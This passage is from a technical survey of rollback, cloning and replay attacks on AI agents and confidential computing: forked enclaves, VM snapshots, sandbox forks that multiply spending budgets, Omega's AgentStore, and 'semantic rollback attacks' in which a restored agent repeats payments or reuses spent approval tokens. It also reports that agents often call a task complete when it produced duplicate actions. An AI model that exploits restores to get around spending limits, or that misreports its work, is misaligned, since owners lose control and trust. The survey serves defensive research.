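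An owner who is an agent's only client has no other client to compare with. If a second copy works on a schedule, it may never contact the owner, who may first learn of it from a bank statement. Comparison also detects a fork only after it has begun, when a copy may already have sent an irreversible payment.

Wilde and colleagues identify another gap, which affects programs that use randomness. A host can give two copies the same state and the same requests, pass on whichever result it prefers, and discard the other copy. The clients see one unbroken history. The paper's example is a lottery, but an agent's language model also uses randomness. A host could run several copies of an agent that handles refunds and keep the one that approved the claim.

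### Enclaves combined with consensus protocols

Systems that use a consensus protocol, in which many machines agree on a single order of events, can still be forked, even though no copy should handle i2 from state s0 once everyone agrees that i1 came before i2. Wilde and colleagues examined 29 systems that combine enclaves with blockchains, mostly to run programs on private data, and found five that a host could fork by cloning. One of these was also open to rollback. Three of the five were running in public, either in full or as a test network.

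| System | What failed | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Phala | A copy cut off from the blockchain could answer queries from an old state, and its replies did not show their age | Put the number of the latest block in every reply, and have enclaves check that they hear from one another |
| Secret Network | The encryption did not cover the address of a query, so another instance of the same program could answer it | Put the address inside the encrypted part |
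| Ten | Copies made after registration could each enter a random draw, though the operator had paid one fee | Give each running copy its own identity and track it on the blockchain |

The limit that failed in Ten most resembles an agent's budget. Ten charged a fee per enclave and allowed each enclave one entry per round. It resisted rollback because the blockchain rejected entries based on an old block, but cloning an enclave still multiplied its entries. Wilde and colleagues confirmed all three weaknesses on test networks and informed the developers. Ten's software was unfinished at the time and did not yet return the random numbers that decide the draw.

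Wilde and colleagues recommend ephemeral identities to prevent cloning. An enclave creates a new pair of cryptographic keys each time it starts and never saves them, so two copies have different keys. A payment service could accept only orders signed with one registered key and refuse those from a clone. Somebody must maintain the list of valid keys and replace an enclave's entry when it restarts after a crash. The keys do not prevent rollback, so a program that saves state also needs to record its updates in the agreed order. Wilde and colleagues advise using both measures for programs that make random choices.

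Ethereum adds a block only about every 12 seconds, and Bitcoin is slower, which limits how often a program can record an update. The enclave, or the client checking its replies, must also reach at least one honest participant, or the host can present an old version of the chain. Some blockchains can also split temporarily. Narrator uses its blockchain to prevent an operator from running two Narrator helpers on one machine, but Wilde and colleagues point out that a split would make this possible. Clients could detect this if each reply included the number and hash of the block it relied on.

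Designers still leave this problem open. *ODYSSEY* (2026), a design for confidential blockchains, addresses rollback but defers protection against clones to future work.

*A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (Fernandez, Brito and colleagues, 2023) describes a defense that uses leases instead of a blockchain. A lease lets a program run for a few seconds, and only one copy can hold it. The program checks its lease every second and before any action that could reveal or save its state, such as sending a message. A copy without a valid lease shuts down, so a cloned agent would stop before sending a payment order. If a program crashes, its lease soon expires and a replacement can start. Leases require a trusted clock, and the service that issues them must also be protected from cloning. Fernandez and colleagues tie the service's database to particular machines and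 protect it with monotonic counters.

### Virtual machines that start twice

Forks are also common outside enclaves. A virtual machine is a complete computer simulated in software, and a snapshot can capture its disk, memory and running programs. Ristenpart and Yilek (2010) found in *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* that programs had often prepared random numbers before a snapshot and used them afterwards, so each time someone started the machine from that snapshot, the programs used the same numbers.

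In their tests, the Firefox browser sent the same secret to two different websites after two restarts, unless the user had moved the mouse enough to add fresh randomness. The secret protects the connection, so anyone who learned it from one site could read the user's traffic with the other. The Apache web server reused random values when signing messages, which lets an observer calculate the server's private key. With one brand of virtual machine software, the reuse occurred in all ten pairs of restarts. With another, it ranged from none to six of the ten. Correcting the machine's clock did not reliably prevent this, because the server often began to answer before the correction.

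Restoring a snapshot also rolls back the operating system's own source of randomness. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) reports cases in which Linux produced the same bits each time it resumed. Ristenpart and Yilek suggest drawing randomness from hardware or another outside source. They also propose mixing the message into the random value, so that different messages get different values even if the source repeats.

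Repeated randomness can undermine an agent's defences against replay. Nonces and idempotency keys have to be unique, but two copies started from one snapshot could generate the same key for two separate payments. The server should then reject the second payment, or treat it as a retry if the two requests are identical.

Virtual machine software can now notify a guest system that it has been restored. QEMU's *Virtual Machine Generation ID Device* describes a random 128-bit identifier that changes when a machine starts from a snapshot. The guest can then reseed its random number generator and mark its copies of shared databases as out of date. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, writes a new identifier each time a machine resumes, and Linux has supported the feature since version 5.18.

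The notice does not reach everything that needs it. Chalios (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, pointed out that Linux reseeds its own random number generator, while other generators and supposedly unique identifiers stay the same in every clone. The slides for *#SNAPSAFETY*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk, call the mechanism "slightly racy", meaning that a program may act before the notice takes effect. The identifier also comes from the host's software, so a hostile host can leave it unchanged. Even an accurate notice shows an agent only that a restore has happened, not how many other copies are running or what they have spent.

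### Sandboxes that fork by design

Many agents now work in sandboxes, isolated environments where they can run code without endangering other systems. According to E2B's manual page *Sandbox forking*, a single call can start up to 100 copies of a running sandbox. Each copy starts with the same files, running programs and data in memory, and the original keeps running. A paused sandbox resumes as the same sandbox, while a snapshot can start new ones at any later time, according to E2B's *Sandbox snapshots*. Vercel and Hyperbrowser offer similar features.

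Developers have good reasons to use them, and E2B suggests trying several approaches in parallel or taking a snapshot before a risky operation. But if the spending record is inside the sandbox, the formula for copies applies even without an attacker. If an agent with $20 left forks into 100 copies at three o'clock, there are then 101 agents with $20 each, and total spending for the day could reach $2,100.

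E2B gives every fork its own ID, but the ID limits spending only if the payment service checks it. An access token in the sandbox's files or memory is the same in every copy, so a service that receives only the token cannot distinguish the copies. They need a shared ledger outside the sandbox that checks the balance and reserves the money in one step. If all 101 copies each request the remaining $20 at once, the ledger can grant one request and refuse the other 100.

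## Agent memory on an untrusted cloud host

A shared ledger can stop copies of an agent from spending the same money, but on a rented machine, the cloud operator may control the disks that hold both the ledger and the agent's memory. Omega, a research system from December 2025, runs agents on such a machine without trusting its operator. Its design uses counters to protect the agents' long-term memory from rollback.

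### Many agents in one confidential machine

Omega relies on AMD's SEV-SNP, a trusted execution environment (TEE) that shields a whole virtual machine from the hypervisor, the host software that runs it. An Nvidia H100 GPU extends this protection to the language model, so the operator cannot read prompts or model weights while the model runs.

Omega runs many agents in one confidential virtual machine because giving each agent its own would take far more resources. In tests, this cut memory use by a factor of about ten, and a new agent started 181 times faster than a new confidential virtual machine. Each agent runs in its own compartment and can reach the network and the disk only through a more privileged layer of Omega's software, which also encrypts and checks the agent's saved memory.

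*When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, describes a hostile operator that controls the hypervisor, decides when each virtual machine runs, and holds the snapshots of its storage. Unless the system has extra defences, the operator can return a confidential virtual machine to an older snapshot, supply out-of-date evidence about its software, or get it to act on replayed messages. The operator can also switch the machine off, which the stated guarantees of Omega and the hardware don't cover.

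An agent's short-term memory stays inside the virtual machine, where the hardware protects it, while the agent handles a request. Long-term memory has to outlast the virtual machine, so Omega writes it to the operator's disk.

### How AgentStore numbers its entries

AgentStore, the part of Omega that holds long-term memory, is a log to which agents add entries. Each application has one log, and all its agents see the entries in the same order. An agent saves its whole state as a single new entry. Omega's privileged layer attaches the next value from a trusted monotonic counter, encrypts the entry in a way that exposes tampering, and writes it to disk. When the agent asks for its state, the same layer decrypts the entry, checks it for tampering, and validates its counter value before returning the content.

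Suppose entry 4 is the morning record, with $0 spent, and entry 7 is the three o'clock record, with $80 spent and approval A used. The operator stops the virtual machine, deletes entries 5 to 7 and starts it again. The four remaining entries decrypt correctly and are numbered 1 to 4 without a gap. Omega can notice the loss only if it learns from another source that the counter had reached 7. It could keep that number in protected memory while it runs, but a restart clears that memory. Chu and colleagues call this attack an offline rollback, and point out that a recovering program cannot tell it from an ordinary crash.

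AgentStore's protection depends on a trusted counter, which neither Omega nor SEV-SNP provides. The Omega paper assumes one is available and cites ROTE, which keeps counters on helper machines, and two later storage systems, but does not specify which of these the prototype uses. The design assumes that the operator cannot lower the counter and that, after a restart, Omega can still reach it and recognise a genuine reply. The paper also does not explain what AgentStore does if the machine crashes after raising the counter but before writing the entry. In ROTE, a crash at that point can lock out the owner.

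Omega also keeps an append-only log of what each application's agents do, including their tool calls and the decisions of its policy checker. It collects these records in protected memory and writes them to disk in batches, which saves time when many agents are busy. If the machine stopped after a payment but before the next batch, the disk could lack any record of the payment, even without a rollback. An auditor might tolerate a short gap, but enforcing a spending limit requires a record of every payment. Omega's designers do not say that the system writes the log entry to disk before sending a payment order.

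### What the tests measured

Omega's evaluation does not test rollback. It measures how fast agents complete tasks on websites, how quickly they start, how long attestation takes, and how well Omega's policies block malicious instructions. Five kinds of attack succeeded in 90 to 100 percent of attempts without the policies and in none with them. All five were attempts to mislead the language model, and none involved restoring an old disk or presenting an old log entry.

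In one of these tests, the attacker tried to make an agent repeat a legitimate action, such as buying an item. A policy that allowed a single call to the purchasing tool stopped every repeat. Enforcing this limit requires counting calls, and the designers do not say where Omega keeps the count or whether it survives a restart. If the count exists only in the virtual machine's memory, a restart resets it and the agent can buy again, even if AgentStore works perfectly.

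The prototype also lacks the hardware privilege levels that the design uses to separate agents from the layer that checks their memory, and the designers tested it without the trusted boot process. They estimate from a separate measurement that the privilege levels would add at most 0.03 percent to an agent's running time.

The designers published no timings for reading or writing AgentStore, so the overhead of its rollback protection is unknown. Waiting for the host slows a confidential virtual machine, so Omega's storage engine bypasses the operating system's kernel and checks the disk directly for completed operations. Lutsch (2026) used kernel bypass and other techniques to make the overhead of secure storage negligible in a prototype of a secure write-ahead log, where a database records each change before applying it.

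A slow counter could take longer than the encryption and disk access. In Omega's tests, one request to a large model took about 1.67 seconds, and checking a tool call against the policy took 40 milliseconds. A TPM counter update would add about 97 milliseconds, or 6 percent, to the model request. A ROTE update would add 1 to 2 milliseconds, or about 0.1 percent. An agent that saves its state once per model call could use either counter with little added delay.

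### A valid attestation from an agent with an old memory

Attestation is a signed statement of which code is running. An Omega user first sends a nonce. The processor signs a report containing the nonce and fingerprints of the first code to load, a public key, and the graphics processor's own report. A virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip, supplies fingerprints of the code that loaded afterwards. If everything matches, the user opens an encrypted connection. Omega then attaches another report to each result, covering the user's input and policy, the agent's code, the model, the result and a new nonce.

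None of these reports covers what the agent read from its long-term memory. If the morning record passed AgentStore's check, the user would receive a valid report, with the right nonce, for a payment the agent should have refused.

Omega's designers proved their attestation protocol correct with Tamarin, the tool that Jangid and colleagues used on enclaves. The main property, slightly simplified, is:

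AttD(U, r, d, c) at time t ⟹ Exe(d, r, c, a) at some time before t

The left side means that user U has checked the report and accepts d as the answer to request r from a platform with configuration c. The right side means that a genuine Omega platform with configuration c computed d for r, using the application configuration a specified in the request. The proof also shows that the attacker learns neither the request nor the answer. Configuration a includes the agent's program, its model, its policy, and data that Omega loads from a trusted registry, such as fine-tuned model weights. The formula has no term for the agent's saved memory, so the property holds whether that memory recorded $80 of spending or none.

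Adding a fingerprint of the memory to the report would not be enough, because the memory changes with every action and there is no published value to compare it with. A developer can publish the correct fingerprint of a program, so if the operator restores an old version to bring back a security flaw, a danger that Chu and colleagues mention, the user can see the mismatch and refuse to connect. The user could store the latest fingerprint of the agent's memory, as the clients of LCM do with their hashes, but would then have to take part whenever the agent restarted.

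Attestation helps indirectly because it can show that the running software includes AgentStore's counter check, so the user knows that Omega will compare the numbers. The user still has to trust the counter. If a service on other machines provides it, somebody has to verify the software on those machines too.

### How two surveys treat stale memory

Forough and colleagues write that confidential computing does not guarantee rollback resistance against a hostile operator unless the system adds a separate mechanism for it. Without strong rollback protection, they write, an agent "may appear correctly attested while operating on stale or adversarially replayed state". They consider this especially serious for agents because persistent memories, delegated tasks and audit logs all depend on state continuity as well as secrecy.

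The survey gives the problem less weight in its scores than in its text. Forough and colleagues rate seven systems on nine security goals. Four systems, including Omega, receive a partial mark for freshness, and none receives a full one. But the survey defines freshness as the timeliness of attestation evidence, delegated authority and returned results, and counts it under coordination between agents. Its only goal for memory is confidentiality, so a system that kept an agent's memory secret but let the operator replace it with last week's copy could receive full marks for memory. The survey's description of Omega does not mention AgentStore, so Omega's partial mark is little evidence of whether the counters would work.

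Forough and colleagues find that most of the evidence on confidential computing for AI comes from single calls to a model, and that it transfers only partly to agents with persistent memory. They also note that banks and other regulated companies may have to show whether a rollback could have invalidated their records of what an agent did. Neither regulators nor researchers have set a standard form for that evidence.

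Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, survey a wider group of "trusted computers", which includes TEEs, blockchains and cryptographic proofs that a computation was correct. The properties they list are confidentiality, integrity and availability. Computational integrity means that a certificate can show that

Output = Program(Input).

An agent's memory is part of its input, and the equation still holds when that memory is out of date. The survey makes a similar point about information from the web. A trusted computer can prove that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that it is raining. Similarly, Omega's encryption can prove that a memory entry came from Omega, but showing that no later entry exists requires a counter or some other outside reference. Blockchains differ from TEEs here because many computers agree on the current state.

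### Replacing the missing counter

Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), like SEV-SNP, shield a whole virtual machine and have no built-in trusted counter. Many earlier designs need only one number or hash stored where the host cannot rewind it, but Chu and colleagues doubt that even this much storage is available in practice. They note that production systems have had to build their own protection. The messaging service Signal, for instance, modified a consensus protocol for its key recovery system.

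A physical TPM is the oldest substitute, but it suits a busy cloud machine poorly. The Omega paper simulates 64 machines that each keep up to 500 agents ready to run. If 500 agents each saved their state once a minute, they would need more than eight counter updates a second, close to a TPM's limit of about ten. At that rate, a single counter location would wear out in under three and a half hours if it lasted 100,000 writes, the endurance that Parno and colleagues reported for chips in 2011. Batching updates or spreading the wear, as Ariadne does, would help. However, the simulation also spreads requests across machines. Machines that already have the agent ready get priority, but the agent can still start on a different one, where a counter in the first machine's TPM is of little use.

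Omega's virtual TPM does not solve the rollback problem. It is software, and if it saved its counter to the operator's disk, the operator could roll back the counter along with the log.

Nimble, the ledger service by Angel and colleagues, keeps the reference on other machines. An application sends each update to a coordinator. The coordinator writes the update to ordinary cloud storage, has three small programs in TEEs record it, and then confirms it. An agent could check its memory against this ledger from any machine. But developers have to decide which state needs protection and change the application to report it. According to Chu and colleagues, adapting HDFS, a widely used distributed file system, took three person-months.

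Nimble's speed on HDFS also depended on batching. The original version sent updates to the ledger in groups of 100. Chu and colleagues point out that an attacker could roll back writes that HDFS had reported as safe but had not yet sent to the ledger. For an agent, those writes could include records of approvals the agent had already used. Sending each update separately prevents this attack but makes every update wait for the ledger.

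### Rollback resistance without changing the application

Rollbaccine, the 2025 system by Chu and colleagues, needs no changes to the application because it works below the file system, where it handles only disk reads and writes. Operating systems already let applications mark writes that must survive a crash, as a database does when it commits a transaction. Rollbaccine reports such a write as complete only after its backup machines confirm that they have received it and every earlier write. It copies all other writes in the background, since an ordinary disk may lose those in a crash anyway.

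In Rollbaccine's standard setup, one machine runs the application and one backup holds a second copy of the disk. The application's machine keeps fingerprints of the disk's contents in protected memory and checks everything it reads against them. After a crash, it fetches the fingerprints from the backup, scans its own disk, and replaces anything that doesn't match. If the operator has swapped in an older copy of the disk, this process restores the newer version.

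Chu and colleagues distinguish this rollback resistance from detection, in which a program will not run on old data but may be unable to recover the new data. A counter alone provides only detection, as does Rollbaccine if the operator attacks every machine at once. Rollbaccine then cannot find a current copy and stops, so the owner loses the service but the agent does not overspend.

Recovery also has to prevent forks. An operator could pretend that a machine had crashed, get the customer to start a replacement, and send some clients to each machine. Rollbaccine gives every restarted machine a new identity, and a separate fault-tolerant service records which machines belong to the current group, so the old machine can no longer take part. The customer also has to trust this service, but Rollbaccine contacts it only during recovery, and many installations can share it.

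How much Rollbaccine slows an application depends on how often the application forces data to disk so that it survives a crash. With the database PostgreSQL, where about one operation in five did this, Rollbaccine reduced throughput by 15 percent and increased delays by 19 percent. In the same test, Microsoft's replicated cloud disk, which does not protect against rollback, reduced throughput by 35 percent and increased delays by 54 percent. Rollbaccine's worst result was with a simulated mail server that constantly forced data to disk, where throughput fell by 71 percent and delays rose to 2.7 times their normal length. An agent that records every payment before sending it would force writes in the same way, but a few payments a minute would not strain the system.

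In the team's tests on HDFS, Rollbaccine was 208 times as fast as Nimble for workloads with many writes. Its fingerprints take up 2.4 gigabytes of memory in the standard setup. Moving their lowest layer to disk reduced this to 0.15 gigabytes but added reads and writes.

Rollbaccine protects only data that the application has forced to disk. Chu and colleagues describe a program that counts password guesses but does not force the new count to disk. An attacker can crash the program before the count is written and guess again, without tampering with the disk. An agent that pays first and saves its spending total later has the same weakness.

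Rollbaccine also does not act on a restore that the agent's own software performs. Agent frameworks often keep many checkpoints in one database. If an employee rewinds the agent, or the framework loads an earlier checkpoint after an error, the disk is still up to date, because its current contents correctly include the old checkpoint. The agent can then repeat a payment even though the cloud operator has done nothing wrong.

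## Duplicate payments and reused approvals after a restore

Zheng and colleagues give an example of how an agent can pay twice when its own framework restores an old state. A user asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent generates a random reference number, completes the transfer, and then asks a receipt service to confirm it. Bob controls that service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent. The framework automatically restores a checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent has no record of having paid. It sends $500 again with a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a new transfer, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

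The bank's duplicate check catches only repeats of the same request, and the restored agent wrote a new one.

### Why the bank sees two payments

Stripe's documentation page *Idempotent requests* describes a typical check for duplicate payments. The check relies on idempotency keys, which Stripe suggests that clients generate at random. If an agent generates its key after the checkpoint, a restore erases the key, and the agent generates a new one that the check doesn't recognize as a duplicate. In version 1 of Stripe's API, keys can also expire after 24 hours, so an agent restored to last week's checkpoint could pay again even with the original key.

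An ordinary program could avoid the first problem by recording its random numbers and reusing them when it runs again. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is not enough for a language model, because rounding on a graphics processor can change the wording of any part of its request. If the agent kept its old key but reworded the payment's description, Stripe would return an error because the details no longer matched the key. That would prevent a second payment, but the agent would not get its receipt.

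Mansoor, Phadke and Rana propose computing the key from the action itself in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026):

k = hash(agent, type of action, contents, time period)

If a restored agent repeats exactly the same request within the same period, the request gets the same key, even if the restore erased the first key. But changing a single word in the contents produces a different key, and so does retrying in the next period. The formula can also block a payment the user wants. If the user owes Bob two identical payments in one period, both get the same key and the bank makes only one.

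### Action replay and authority resurrection

Zheng and colleagues call these failures "semantic rollback attacks" and divide them into two classes. In action replay, a restored agent repeats an irreversible action it has already completed, such as the $500 transfer. Each crash and restore can add another duplicate. An auditor would have trouble spotting the duplicates because every transfer has its own reference number and looks legitimate by itself.

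Action replay doesn't need an attacker, since a power cut at the same moment would also have made the bank pay twice.

In authority resurrection, a restore brings back a credential that the agent has already used. In the paper's example, an employee asks an agent to delete one customer's data, and a manager approves. The agent receives a single-use token and uses it to delete the data. The employee then restores the agent to its state just after the approval and tells it to delete a different customer's data. The agent still has the token but has no memory of using it. If the server checks only the token's signature, it accepts the token again.

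That server does not record that the agent has used the token, and it does not check which customer the approval covers. Checking the customer would stop the second deletion but not a repeat of an approved payment. Recording used tokens would stop both, unless the agent could exchange the old approval for a fresh token.

### Ten restores and two reused approvals

Zheng and colleagues tested both classes with Claude Code, running Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-32B instead of an Anthropic model. They simulated a bank, a cloud provider and an approval service, and placed each checkpoint shortly before the irreversible action. All 10 trials with a restore produced a duplicate, and none of the 10 trials without a restore did. The approval service accepted a used token in both attempts when it checked only signatures, but rejected every attempt when it kept a record of used tokens.

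The difference between 10 out of 10 and 0 out of 10 is too large to be chance, so the restores caused the duplicates in this set-up. We can't tell from these trials how often this would happen elsewhere, because there were too few of them and they all used the same model and agent program. At 95 percent confidence, 10 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent, and 2 out of 2 with a rate as low as 16 percent.

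The bank's design made duplicates almost certain because it recognised a repeated transfer by its reference number, and a new random number will almost never match the old one, whichever model generates it. Zheng and colleagues report no trial in which the bank compared amounts and recipients, or in which the agent's software supplied the original number after a restore.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) gives more evidence that a stable key can prevent duplicates. It graded 25,930 runs in which recent models used simulated services with faults such as lost replies and delayed requests. In one set of runs, every service accepted keys, and agents often resent a request while the first was still on its way. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate. In two other retries, the agent made up a new key, and both caused duplicates. Another 56 retries followed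 a first attempt without a key, and 68 percent of them caused a duplicate.

Li's agents remembered their first attempt, which may be why so few of them changed the key. A restored agent cannot reuse a key that its checkpoint does not contain. Memory also helped when a service carried out a request but its reply got lost. The six strongest models, which had instructions to perform every action exactly once, usually checked the outcome before retrying, and caused duplicates in only 0.5 percent of these runs. A timeout prompted them to check, but an agent restored to a moment before its transfer sees no timeout, so it has less reason to look for an earlier payment.

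The agent's own report is also a poor way to find duplicates. In Li's main experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and in 90 percent of those runs the agent reported the task as completed.

### Complaints about twelve frameworks

Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of repeated actions and related problems in 12 agent frameworks. They conclude that none of the frameworks ensures that a tool call takes effect exactly once. The main findings fall into several groups:

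| Finding | Frameworks | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Tools run again when a paused agent resumes | LangGraph | Documented behaviour |
| A rewind leaves outside systems as they were | Google ADK | Documented limitation |
| Undo reverts the work of unrelated agents | Cursor | Fault in a rewind feature |
| Agents, steps or tool calls run twice | CrewAI, AutoGen, OpenAI Agents, Claude Code, OpenHands, Vercel AI, LiveKit | Faults not clearly linked to a restore |
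| A retry charges a customer again | n8n | Fault in handling retries |
| The agent accepts an old message again | OpenClaw | Security weakness |

Only the findings for LangGraph, Google ADK and Cursor clearly involve a return to saved state. None of the 12 findings describes an actual attack. The survey is good evidence that agent software often repeats actions, but not that restores are the usual cause or that criminals exploit them.

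LangGraph intentionally reruns some code when an agent resumes after a pause for human input. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, Anthony complained that his team saw duplicate log entries each time this happened. The reply explained that LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from the beginning, and that developers should assume any code before the pause will run again. Repeated log entries do little harm, but a payment made before the pause could go out twice.

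The reply recommended moving work that must run only once into an earlier step, or saving a marker in the agent's state showing that the work is done. A marker is enough for an ordinary pause, but it fails if someone restores a checkpoint from before the marker was saved, because the restore removes the marker and doesn't reverse the payment. According to Zheng and colleagues, a LangGraph maintainer has confirmed that steps run again and acknowledged that the architecture makes this hard to fix.

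Google's manual for its Agent Development Kit (ADK) also documents the limits of rewinding a session. The page *Rewind sessions for agents* makes developers responsible for restoring any external system their agent has changed. It also advises against rewinding an active session, because ADK saves the parts of a session in separate steps and they could end up inconsistent.

Some of the survey's other evidence is weaker. The LiveKit entry describes tools that fire twice, but the title of the report it cites is about duplicate requests to the language model and doubled costs. Zheng and colleagues also cite an "industry study" which found that LangGraph, CrewAI and Google ADK lack built-in protection against duplicate execution. The study is a blog post, *Checkpoints Are Not Durable Execution* (Schneider, 2026), published by Diagrid, which sells software for recovering interrupted programs.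 The criticism may be correct, but Diagrid has a commercial interest in it. Direct tests are better evidence. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, ran tests without a language model and found that some frameworks repeat completed work after a crash.

### A token that returned and a message that worked twice

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys for other programs and issues tokens that give access to them. Customers can limit how many times a token works, including to a single use. In 2024, a user reported that a single-use token had reappeared after a restore and could not be revoked. The user had used the token to create the snapshot from which Vault was later restored. The snapshot probably captured the database before Vault removed the token. Restoring it would then have brought the token back, because a restore overwrites Vault's current state with the snapshot's data, according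 to HashiCorp's instructions.

Zheng and colleagues cite the report as proof that authority resurrection occurs in real infrastructure. The fault it describes involved neither an attacker nor an AI agent, and they do not mention anyone using the token again. But the report shows a limit of the defence that worked in their tests. If an administrator uses a backup to restore the server that records used tokens, every token used since that backup was made could become valid again, even if nobody has rewound an agent.

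OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users can reach through chat services, including Nextcloud Talk. When someone messages it there, Nextcloud sends it a signed notification called a webhook. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's Nextcloud Talk webhook replay could trigger duplicate inbound processing* (2026), OpenClaw checked the signature but kept no lasting record of the webhooks it had handled. An attacker who captured a genuine webhook could therefore resend it and have it accepted again after a restart or once a limited protection period had passed.

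The signature covered a random value as well as the message, but this did not prevent a replay once OpenClaw had lost its record of earlier webhooks. OpenClaw could lose this record without anyone restoring an older state, so this was a replay and not a rollback.

The advisory, published on 3 March 2026, rates the weakness as moderate and lists duplicate actions and "noise" as its consequences. It does not report any exploitation. OpenClaw's developers fixed the weakness in version 2026.2.25, which keeps a permanent record of handled webhooks and checks it before acting on a new one.

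### A log of irreversible actions

Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, which would apply the same idea to the agent's outgoing requests. It would sit between the agent and its tools and log every irreversible call, including the tool's name, the details of the request and the branch of the agent's history. Because it would gather further context from the operating system, developers would not have to change their agent framework.

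After a restore, a small language model would compare each new call with the log. It would ignore details that normally change, such as reference numbers and times, and look for changes in meaning, such as a new amount or recipient. ACRFence would then respond in one of three ways:

- If the call means the same as an earlier one, ACRFence returns the recorded response without carrying out the action again.
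- If the meaning has changed, it blocks the call, shows the earlier entry, and requires an explicit fork with a new branch identifier.
- If the call would reuse a spent credential, it tells the agent before the agent makes the call.

In the $500 example, the agent would receive its original receipt and Bob would not get a second payment. The option to fork matters because users often rewind an agent to try something different, which they couldn't do if the system always returned old results.

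Zheng and colleagues tested the attacks but did not build ACRFence. They acknowledge that its model could misjudge a call or be deceived by an attacker, and they leave its accuracy and speed to future work. Suppose a company owes a supplier $500 on each of two invoices. If the payments differ only in their invoice numbers, the model could mistake the invoice number for a reference number that it should ignore. ACRFence would then return the first payment's receipt and leave the second invoice unpaid. If the model instead mistook a reworded duplicate for a new action, ACRFence would require a fork, and approving the fork could let the duplicate payment through.

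The paper does not specify who may approve a fork. If the agent or the person directing it can approve one, the employee in the deletion example could declare a new branch. A warning about a spent token would not stop that employee either, so the server would still have to reject the token. The design also does not cover a crash after the agent sends a payment but before the bank replies, which would leave the log with a request but no response to return.

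*Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026) describes ToolPro, which handles a similar problem without asking a model to judge meaning. In ToolPro, an agent writes a short program that calls several services. If the program fails partway, the agent repairs it and runs it again. ToolPro repeats requests that only read data, but if a completed request changed something, it returns the recorded result instead of sending the request again. This is safe only if the repaired program does not try to revise an action that has already taken effect, so ToolPro restricts when it reuses results.

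Ding and colleagues also conclude that systems should record irreversible effects and return the old results after a restore. They found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed.

A simpler option for payments is to stop the model from choosing the key. Li suggests that the agent's software assign one key to each intended action and replace any new key that the model supplies on a retry. For the key to survive a restore, the software would have to store it in a ledger outside the agent's checkpoints. A user's instruction to pay Bob $500 would then have the same key before and after the crash. As long as Stripe still had the key, it would return the first receipt if the request was identical and an error if the model had changed it. This works best when each payment comes from a separate instruction. If the agent decides which bills to pay, the software still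 has to determine whether a new request is a second payment or a retry of the first.

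## Five recovery failures in five agent frameworks

Resuming an agent from a checkpoint can cause other failures besides a duplicate payment. In August 2026, Wu and colleagues described five kinds of recovery failure and measured how often ordinary restores caused each one in five agent systems.

### What each checkpoint restores

LangGraph and CrewAI are software frameworks for building agents. Hermes is a general-purpose agent that edits files and runs commands, and Cline is a coding agent that works inside a code editor. E2B provides the sandboxes whose copies can multiply a budget. Their checkpoints cover very different things:

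| System | When it saves | What a restore brings back | What it leaves as it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | After each step | Messages, intermediate results, pending steps | Files and running programs |
| CrewAI | After each finished task, by default | Settings, task progress, outputs, agent memory | Files and running programs |
| Hermes | Before it edits files or runs certain destructive commands | Project files, minus the latest turn of conversation | Earlier conversation and running programs |
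| Cline | After it edits a file or runs a command | Files, conversation or both, as the user chooses | Running programs and files outside the project |
| E2B | When the developer asks | All files and memory in the sandbox, including running programs | Everything outside the sandbox |

If a developer replays a LangGraph agent from an earlier checkpoint, LangGraph skips the steps before that checkpoint and runs the later ones again. The repeated steps include calls to the language model and requests to other services, according to LangChain's manual page *Checkpointers*.

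Restoring CrewAI agents from a checkpoint can drop a guardrail, which is a check that a task's output has to pass. CrewAI rebuilds the agents from the checkpoint file, and it lists guardrails written as program code among the things the file cannot hold. If such a guardrail rejected every payment order above $100, the restored agents would work without it until a developer put it back. CrewAI does save guardrails written in plain language, and it warns when it writes a checkpoint that leaves out a code guardrail.

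Checkpoints in Hermes are off by default. Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that a rollback normally restores only the files that Hermes itself changed and keeps any later edits by the user. It also undoes the latest turn of the conversation so that the agent's view matches the files. This works if the checkpoint comes from the latest turn, but if the user restores files from five turns ago, the conversation still goes back only one turn. Hermes also skips files larger than 10 megabytes and projects with more than 50,000 files.

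In Cline, the user can restore the files and keep the conversation. Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends this when the discussion has been useful but the code changes broke something. It also says that with checkpoints, "the cost of a mistake drops to nearly zero". This is fair for a bad edit, but restoring a checkpoint cannot unsend an email the agent has already sent.

An E2B snapshot normally captures files and memory at the same moment. E2B also offers a snapshot that holds only files. A sandbox restored from one of these has to reboot, and the programs it was running are lost.

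### Execution continuity

Wu and colleagues divide everything an agent depends on into three parts. In slightly simplified form, an agent resumes from

X = (S_saved, S_other, W_now)

S_saved is the old state of everything inside the recovery boundary. S_other is the state of the agent system's remaining components, which may have kept running, started fresh or come from a different backup. W_now is the state of the outside world at the moment of the restore. In the spending example, S_saved is the morning record of $0, and W_now includes a bank account with $80 less in it. Each part can be accurate by itself even though the three have never existed at the same time.

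Execution continuity requires that the facts, decisions and effects on which security depends all belong to one history that could have happened without any restore. Wu and colleagues take from Memoir two ways a restore can break this requirement. It can produce an invalid combination, such as a passing test result next to a file that never passed the test. It can also produce a valid state from which the agent takes an invalid step. For example, "approved but not yet paid" is a normal state for an invoice, but if the payment has already gone out, no history without a restore allows the agent to pay again from that state.

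Unlike state continuity, which requires saved state to move only forward, execution continuity allows an agent to go back, provided that whatever it relies on afterwards still holds. Execution continuity can fail even when the agent's record is the newest one, so a monotonic counter is not enough to protect it.

### How each failure happens

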